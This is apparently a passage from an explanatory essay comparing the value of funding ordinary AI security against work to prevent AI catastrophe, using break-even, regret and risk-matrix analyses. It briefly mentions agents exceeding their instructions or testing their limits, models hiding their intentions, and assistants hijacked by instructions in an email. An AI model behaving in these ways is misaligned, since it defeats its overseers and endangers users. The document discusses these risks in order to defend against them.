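- A security programme reduces ordinary losses from attacks on AI systems, now $400 million a year, by 5%.
- A catastrophe programme aims to prevent a disaster that would cost $10 trillion. The disaster has a yearly probability *p*, which the programme lowers by 0.01% of *p*.
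- A shared measure, tighter permissions for agents, reduces the ordinary losses by 3% and lowers *p* by 0.005% of *p*.

These are very small changes in *p*. If *p* is 2%, the catastrophe programme lowers it to 1.9998%. The expected savings each year are:

Security: $400 million × 5% = $20 million

Catastrophe: $10 trillion × 0.01% × *p* = $1 billion × *p*

Shared: $400 million × 3% + $10 trillion × 0.005% × *p* = $12 million + $500 million × *p*

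The first two programmes break even when $1 billion × *p* equals $20 million, so *p* is 2%. The shared measure starts $8 million behind the security programme and overtakes it when $500 million × *p* exceeds $8 million, so *p* must be above 1.6%. It beats the catastrophe programme when $500 million × *p* is less than $12 million, so *p* must be below 2.4%. The shared measure is therefore the best of the three when *p* is between 1.6% and 2.4%.

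The last column of the table shows what happens if the catastrophe programme is ten times as effective and lowers *p* by 0.1% of *p*.

| *p* (invented) | Security | Catastrophe | Shared | Catastrophe, ten times as effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | $20m | $1m | $12.5m | $10m |
| 1% | $20m | $10m | $17m | $100m |
| 2% | $20m | $20m | $22m | $200m |
| 3% | $20m | $30m | $27m | $300m |

The more effective programme breaks even with security when *p* is 0.2%, and the shared measure is no longer the best choice at any value of *p*. If the shared measure's effect on *p* also grew tenfold, it would be best when *p* is between 0.16% and 0.24%. The effectiveness of the work matters as much as *p* in this calculation and is probably no easier to measure, though the public argument has been mostly about *p*.

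A published probability used in the formula should match the disaster and period being modeled. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. $100 billion is a hundredth of the loss in the example. The period matters because a 2% chance every year adds up to about 18% over ten years.

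### Who is spending the money

The firm that runs the email assistant will mainly count its own losses. Suppose the $10 trillion disaster would cost the firm $100 million (another invented figure). At a *p* of 2%, the catastrophe programme would save the firm an expected $200 a year, so its board would sensibly buy better security instead. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) describes extinction risks as market failures because whoever pays to reduce them gets no noticeable benefit.

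An AI developer also bears only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe, but it can make improvements that its customers cannot, such as training a model to stay within its permissions, and every customer benefits. Some developers have set thresholds that resemble an expected-loss calculation. According to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026), xAI defines a catastrophic misuse event as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from certain attacks, while the company Magic uses a tenfold fall in what an attack costs the attacker. xAI's threshold measures harm, but Magic's does not, because cheaper attacks cause more harm only if people carry out more of them or choose bigger targets.

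A government should count losses across its whole population, so it has more reason than any firm to pay for work on catastrophic risk. It can also require firms to take measures such as reporting incidents, at little cost to the public budget. However, much of the benefit of preventing a global disaster goes to other countries, so each government is tempted to wait for others to pay.

For a charitable funder, neglectedness matters most. If a bank would have paid for a security programme anyway, a charity that pays for it has only saved the bank money. Much catastrophic-risk research has no commercial buyer, which is a good reason for a charity to consider it. The same is true of some ordinary security work, such as helping volunteers who maintain free software packages, or helping small water utilities that have no security staff.

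### What the calculation leaves out

The example's $10 trillion cost for the disaster doesn't include deaths. American policymakers value a life at around $10 million, according to *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025). At that rate, a million deaths alone would cost $10 trillion. If the disaster killed a billion people, the break-even *p* would fall from 2% to 0.002%.

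Jones, an economist at Stanford, uses this value to estimate how much the US should spend. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. If the danger falls within the next two decades, that could justify spending 5% of GDP a year, depending on how well the spending works. For comparison, Jones estimates that the US gave up about 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%.

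In most of the cases Jones modelled, spending at least 1% of GDP a year was worthwhile even without counting future generations. But the ideal amount varies widely. The investment newsletter *preventing the terminator scenario* quotes figures from the same model of 5.9% of GDP if the work would remove a fifth of the risk instead of half, and 29.5% if people also value the lives of their children and grandchildren. Gilson (2026) reports for Stanford's business school that Jones admits to not knowing exactly what the right number is.

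*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) goes further, finding that society should be willing to give up at least 10% of its consumption every year to avoid AI doom, even at the lowest probabilities that AI experts give. It calls the present underinvestment in safety "colossal". But the 10% figure is for removing the risk completely, which no existing research programme can offer. The result is good evidence that removing the risk is worth a lot of money if those probabilities are right, but weak evidence about what another million in funding would achieve.

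The $400 million estimate of ordinary losses is also less reliable than it looks, because cyber losses are heavy-tailed, meaning a few rare events cause much of the total. Suppose, again with invented figures, that losses are $100 million in 19 years out of 20 and $6.1 billion in the other, which still averages $400 million a year. An analyst with ten years of records would have a 60% chance of seeing no bad year, and in that case would value the security programme at $5 million instead of $20 million.

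Real data show signs of this problem. *Sovereign by necessity* (2026) cites an International Monetary Fund finding that extreme cyber losses quadrupled in size after 2017. *Modeling Local Exploit Hazard* (2026) estimates the risk to a single organisation with a standard formula that allows for occasional large losses. According to the paper, the formula still understates the most extreme ones.

A dollar total also doesn't distinguish steady losses from sudden ones. One expert in the study by Saeri and colleagues claimed that cyberattacks involving AI already cost far more than $20 billion a year, which over five years would pass the panel's threshold for a catastrophe. Businesses can insure against a steady loss like that and plan around it, but they would have much more trouble recovering if they lost the same amount in one week.

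The example also assumes that the security programme does nothing to prevent the disaster, but hijacked agents or a stolen model might help cause it. If the security programme lowered *p* by 0.001% of *p*, the break-even point with the catastrophe programme would rise from 2% to about 2.2%.

Timing can favour either kind of work. Tighter permissions save money in the first year, while research on controlling advanced AI may take ten years to produce anything useful. At a discount rate of 3%, $20 million saved in ten years is worth about $15 million today. But the research is useless if it starts too late, whereas a firm can usually tighten its permissions after a year of heavy losses.

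Finally, a total in dollars doesn't show who bears the harm. Another of Saeri's experts argued that attacks on civil society groups tend to do more harm than attacks on other organisations, because these groups hold personal data about some of the world's most vulnerable people. A leak from a refugee charity might endanger lives while hardly changing the $400 million.

### A published model of ransomware with AI

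In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack. Their most detailed example is a ransomware attack on medium-sized firms with 75 to 250 employees, in which criminals break in through flaws in internet-facing software, lock the firm's files and demand payment.

The researchers first estimated the yearly losses without AI:

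| Input | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 1 | 10 | 40 |
| Attempts per group per year | 75 | 200 | 500 |
| Recovery cost per successful attack | $300,000 | $650,000 | $1.5 million |
| Average ransom per successful attack | $50,000 | $165,000 | $400,000 |

The ransom is an average over all victims, of whom the team assumed about 30% pay. For an attack to succeed, the criminals have to complete nine uncertain steps, such as breaking in (60%), running their own code (50%) and encrypting the files (80%). Multiplying the nine probabilities gives 6.4%. The expected loss is then

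10 groups × 200 attempts × 6.4% × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

Every input is a judgement based on patchy data. For instance, the researchers reached the figure of ten groups by assuming that 700 criminals and gangs rent ransomware, then estimating in stages what share of them would make this particular attack. They say the sources for one of the shares they used were unclear. Using the low estimates for both the number of groups and the number of attempts, there would be 75 attacks a year. Using the high estimates for both, there would be 20,000.

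The team then estimated how AI changes each input. Nine cybersecurity experts judged what attackers could do with an AI system that solved particular tasks on two hacking benchmarks. This took so long that the team used human experts only for the ransomware scenario. It also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five different experts for all nine scenarios. Finally, a computer drew values at random from the estimated ranges many thousands of times to produce a range of yearly losses.

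| AI available to the criminals | Low (5th percentile) | Most likely | High (95th percentile) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best models of October 2025 | $9 million | $103 million | $1.7 billion |
| A model that solves the hardest benchmark tasks | $30 million | $196 million | $2.9 billion |

These results come from Claude's estimates. The $103 million is the peak of a lopsided range whose average is much higher, so its closeness to the earlier $102 million doesn't mean that AI made no difference. The human experts expected larger increases than Claude did, in some cases by more than a factor of ten.

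Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions. They did not model how defenders might use AI in response, and they think it would be better to estimate the worst cases separately, because experts find it hard to include rare disasters in an average. The model covers only criminals who use AI, so it does not estimate the cost of a hijacked email assistant.

A second model produces a very different estimate. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) assumes $500 billion in yearly cybercrime losses and divides them among types of attack. It attributes $55 billion to ransomware against small and medium-sized firms, based on 500,000 attempts and a 20% success rate. Much of the difference comes from scope, since Murray's team counted only one type of criminal group and one way of breaking in. But the success rates also differ by a factor of about three (20% versus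 6.4%), and the 2026 paper warns that its values are only illustrative.

### Tiny probabilities and missing base rates

If a funder counts everyone who might ever live, the loss from extinction is so large that almost any probability above zero justifies almost any expense. The calculation then depends mostly on a made-up number, and no other problem gets any money.

Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, accept part of this objection. They say that an argument based on future generations would require extreme sacrifices from people alive now, so a democratic government cannot use it as a guide. But they argue that governments should still spend much more on preventing catastrophes, because ordinary cost-benefit analysis, which counts the people alive today, supports it. This is a good reply for risks of around 1%, but it doesn't help with a risk of one in a billion, which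 a government can reasonably ignore.

A funder should also ask whether the programme lowers *p* at all. Because the loss is very large, small increases in *p* matter as well as small decreases. If research intended to prevent a disaster helped developers release dangerous systems sooner, it might raise *p* by 0.01% of its value. The direction of such a small effect is hard to know, so a funder should want a convincing account of how the work would prevent harm.

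The lack of a base rate (how often something has happened before) is a more serious objection. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that putting numbers on speculation makes it look more rigorous than it is. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, the blogger titotal explains that past deaths do not help estimate the risk because AI has caused too few to show a trend, and a trend would describe today's systems rather than the future ones people worry about.

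Even for conventional disasters, recorded events may be far smaller than the one being assessed. GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page summarises a July 2026 report on whether AI could enable a catastrophic attack on the American power grid. Such an attack would have to leave around 100 million people without power for roughly a week, about 10,000 times the disruption of any recorded cyberattack on a grid.

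*A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus, argues that numbers make forecasters accountable because others can check who was right. That works for forecasts about next year's AI systems, but nobody will be able to score a forecast of extinction, and someone who is good at near-term forecasts may not be good at forecasting extinction.

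Even a funder who refuses to estimate *p* acts on an implicit estimate. In the worked example, choosing the security programme means acting as if *p* were below 1.6%.

Using an average for *p* causes a different problem. Bates argues in *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* that averages mislead when the uncertainty covers several orders of magnitude. Suppose a funder is 90% sure that *p* is 0.1% but thinks there is a 10% chance that it is 20% (invented figures). At the average of about 2.1%, the shared measure has the highest expected saving, $22 million. But security work would save more if *p* were 0.1%, and the catastrophe programme would save more if it were 20%. A funder who could find out which was true before choosing would save an expected $38 million, so research that settled the question would be worth up to about $16 million a year.

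### Choosing without a single probability

Break-even analysis finds the value of *p* at which the funder's decision changes, so people only need to agree on whether *p* is higher or lower than that value. Two people who think *p* is 5% and 30% can both favour the catastrophe programme if both estimates are above the break-even point. The funder can also calculate how effective the programme would need to be. If *p* is only 0.1%, the catastrophe programme would have to lower it by 0.2% of *p* to match the security programme, 20 times as much as the original example assumed. The method gives no answer if people's estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point.

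Minimising regret can help in that case. Regret is the difference between what a choice saves and what the best choice would have saved. The funder picks the lowest and highest plausible values of *p*, finds the largest regret for each option, and chooses the option with the smallest. The table uses the invented figures, with *p* ranging from 0.1% to 5%. It adds a fourth option that splits the money equally, assuming that half the money does half the good.

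| Choice | Saving if *p* is 0.1% | Saving if *p* is 5% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security | $20m | $20m | $30m |
| Catastrophe | $1m | $50m | $19m |
| Shared measure | $12.5m | $37m | $13m |
| Half on security, half on catastrophe | $10.5m | $35m | $15m |

The shared measure is the safest choice here, although it is not the best at either value of *p*. This result depends on the lowest and highest values considered. If the highest plausible *p* is above 6.2%, the catastrophe programme has the smallest regret, so someone who wants more money for catastrophe work only has to persuade the funder to consider a higher value.

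A third approach sets a minimum amount for each risk and divides the rest according to expected savings. Bengio's group proposed a rule of this kind, a minimum share for safety research. A minimum is easy to explain, and it keeps some experts working on a risk that may suddenly become urgent. But the amount is arbitrary, and it can keep poor projects funded because money is reserved for that risk.

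Break-even analysis is probably the best of the three models to start with because it shows which disagreements affect the decision. If those disagreements remain, comparing regret is useful, provided the funder tries several ranges. Setting a minimum makes the most sense for a government, which has to keep expertise for many years and cannot recalculate its budget whenever a forecast changes.

### Why coloured risk matrices can misrank

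Many organisations compare risks with a matrix, a coloured grid with likelihood on one axis and severity on the other, and deal with the risks in red squares first. Sorting risks into these broad categories still involves judging their probabilities, even though no one has to state precise figures.

Suppose an office uses three levels for each side and multiplies them to get a score (all invented):

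| Level | Yearly likelihood | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Below 1% | Below $10 million |
| 2 | 1% to 10% | $10 million to $1 billion |
| 3 | Above 10% | Above $1 billion |

A risk matrix that multiplies a likelihood category by an impact category can rank a smaller risk above a larger one. For example, a 9% chance of losing $900 million scores 2 × 2 = 4, while an 11% chance of losing $11 million scores 3 × 2 = 6, even though the expected losses are $81 million and $1.2 million. Cutting a continuous scale into categories causes this error. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists it among 24 problems with the method. *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (Cox, 2008) estimates that a typical matrix can correctly and clearly compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

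This scoring underrates catastrophes especially because the top category has no upper limit. The ordinary losses of $400 million a year from the worked example would score 3 × 2 = 6. If *p* were 0.9%, the $10 trillion disaster would score only 1 × 3 = 3, even though its expected loss of $90 billion a year is 225 times as large.

The office would still make the right choice by funding security first. At a *p* of 0.9%, the security programme saves $20 million and the catastrophe programme $9 million. But the matrix would give the right answer only by chance, because it contains no information about what each programme achieves. Krisper recommends replacing matrices with fully quantitative methods. A small office may not have the data for that, but it can at least write its likelihood and loss estimates as ranges and multiply them.

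### Measures that serve both aims

Some measures reduce ordinary attacks and also make catastrophe or loss of control less likely.

| Measure | How it helps with ordinary attacks | How it might help prevent a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow permissions | A hijacked assistant cannot open or send much | An agent that exceeds its instructions can do less |
| Isolation | An intruder cannot move from one system to the next | Agents cannot reach the internet or each other without approval |
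| Logging | Investigators can find out what an attacker took | Developers can spot agents testing their limits |
| Incident reporting | Other firms can fix the same flaw | Regulators learn about near misses before a disaster |
| Protecting model weights | A thief cannot copy a valuable product | Criminals or hostile states cannot run the model without its safeguards |

The first three have the best evidence. In the second attack on LiteLLM, an overly powerful token let the attacker take over the company's repositories. Before the Hugging Face intrusion, a shared credential for the package repository helped OpenAI's agents. In both cases, narrower access would have limited the damage, whether the intruder was a human or an AI. The warnings that OpenAI missed show that logs are useful only if someone with the authority to stop a test reads them.

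Incident reporting would also gradually give forecasters some of the base rates they lack, through reports of near misses. The argument for protecting weights rests more on what a thief could do than on known cases. One of Saeri's experts observed that hacking a company to steal a model costs far less than training one. Protection matters most for a developer's strongest unreleased models and does nothing once the developer has published the weights.

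Other measures mainly serve either security or the prevention of catastrophe. Delaying package updates, fixing an SQL injection flaw and checking a supplier's bank details all prevent ordinary losses, but it is hard to see how they would restrain an advanced AI system acting on its own. Research on whether a model is hiding its intentions could matter enormously if such systems appear, but it does little for a firm whose assistant openly follows instructions in a stranger's email. Tests of whether a model can help make a biological weapon also mainly address catastrophic risk.

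Some people conclude that the shared measures are enough. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) sets out their argument that AI can threaten humanity only through human frailty, that there are already good reasons to reduce that frailty, and that there is therefore little need to spend much on scenarios such as an AI takeover. The paper considers the last step open to debate. The worked example supports that doubt, because some of the risk remains even if tighter permissions are worth having for other reasons, and when *p* is above 2.4%, the specialised programme removes more of it for the same money.

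The two aims can also conflict. Detailed logs help investigators understand an agent, but they also collect private messages in one place where a thief can find them. A developer can reduce this problem by deleting old records and restricting who may read the rest, but the deleted records may have contained evidence of a slow attack. Attackers as well as defenders can learn from a detailed incident report, so it is usually better to wait until users have had time to install the fix before publishing the technical steps.

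An emergency switch that lets a developer shut down its model everywhere would be valuable if agents were out of control. But in the hypothetical group of 50 water plants that share an AI adviser, an attacker who gained control of the switch could disable the adviser at every plant at once. The plants would need to be able to run safely without the adviser before anybody installed the switch.

The hardest conflict is over who may use the most capable models. Restricting access makes it harder for criminals and hostile states to misuse them, but it also keeps them from defenders. *Sovereign by necessity* argues that when a country loses access to advanced models, its firms are less able to defend themselves against a growing threat and become less productive than foreign competitors. How much a restriction weakens security depends largely on how soon attackers can get an equally good model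 elsewhere. If they can get one within a few months, defenders need access before then.
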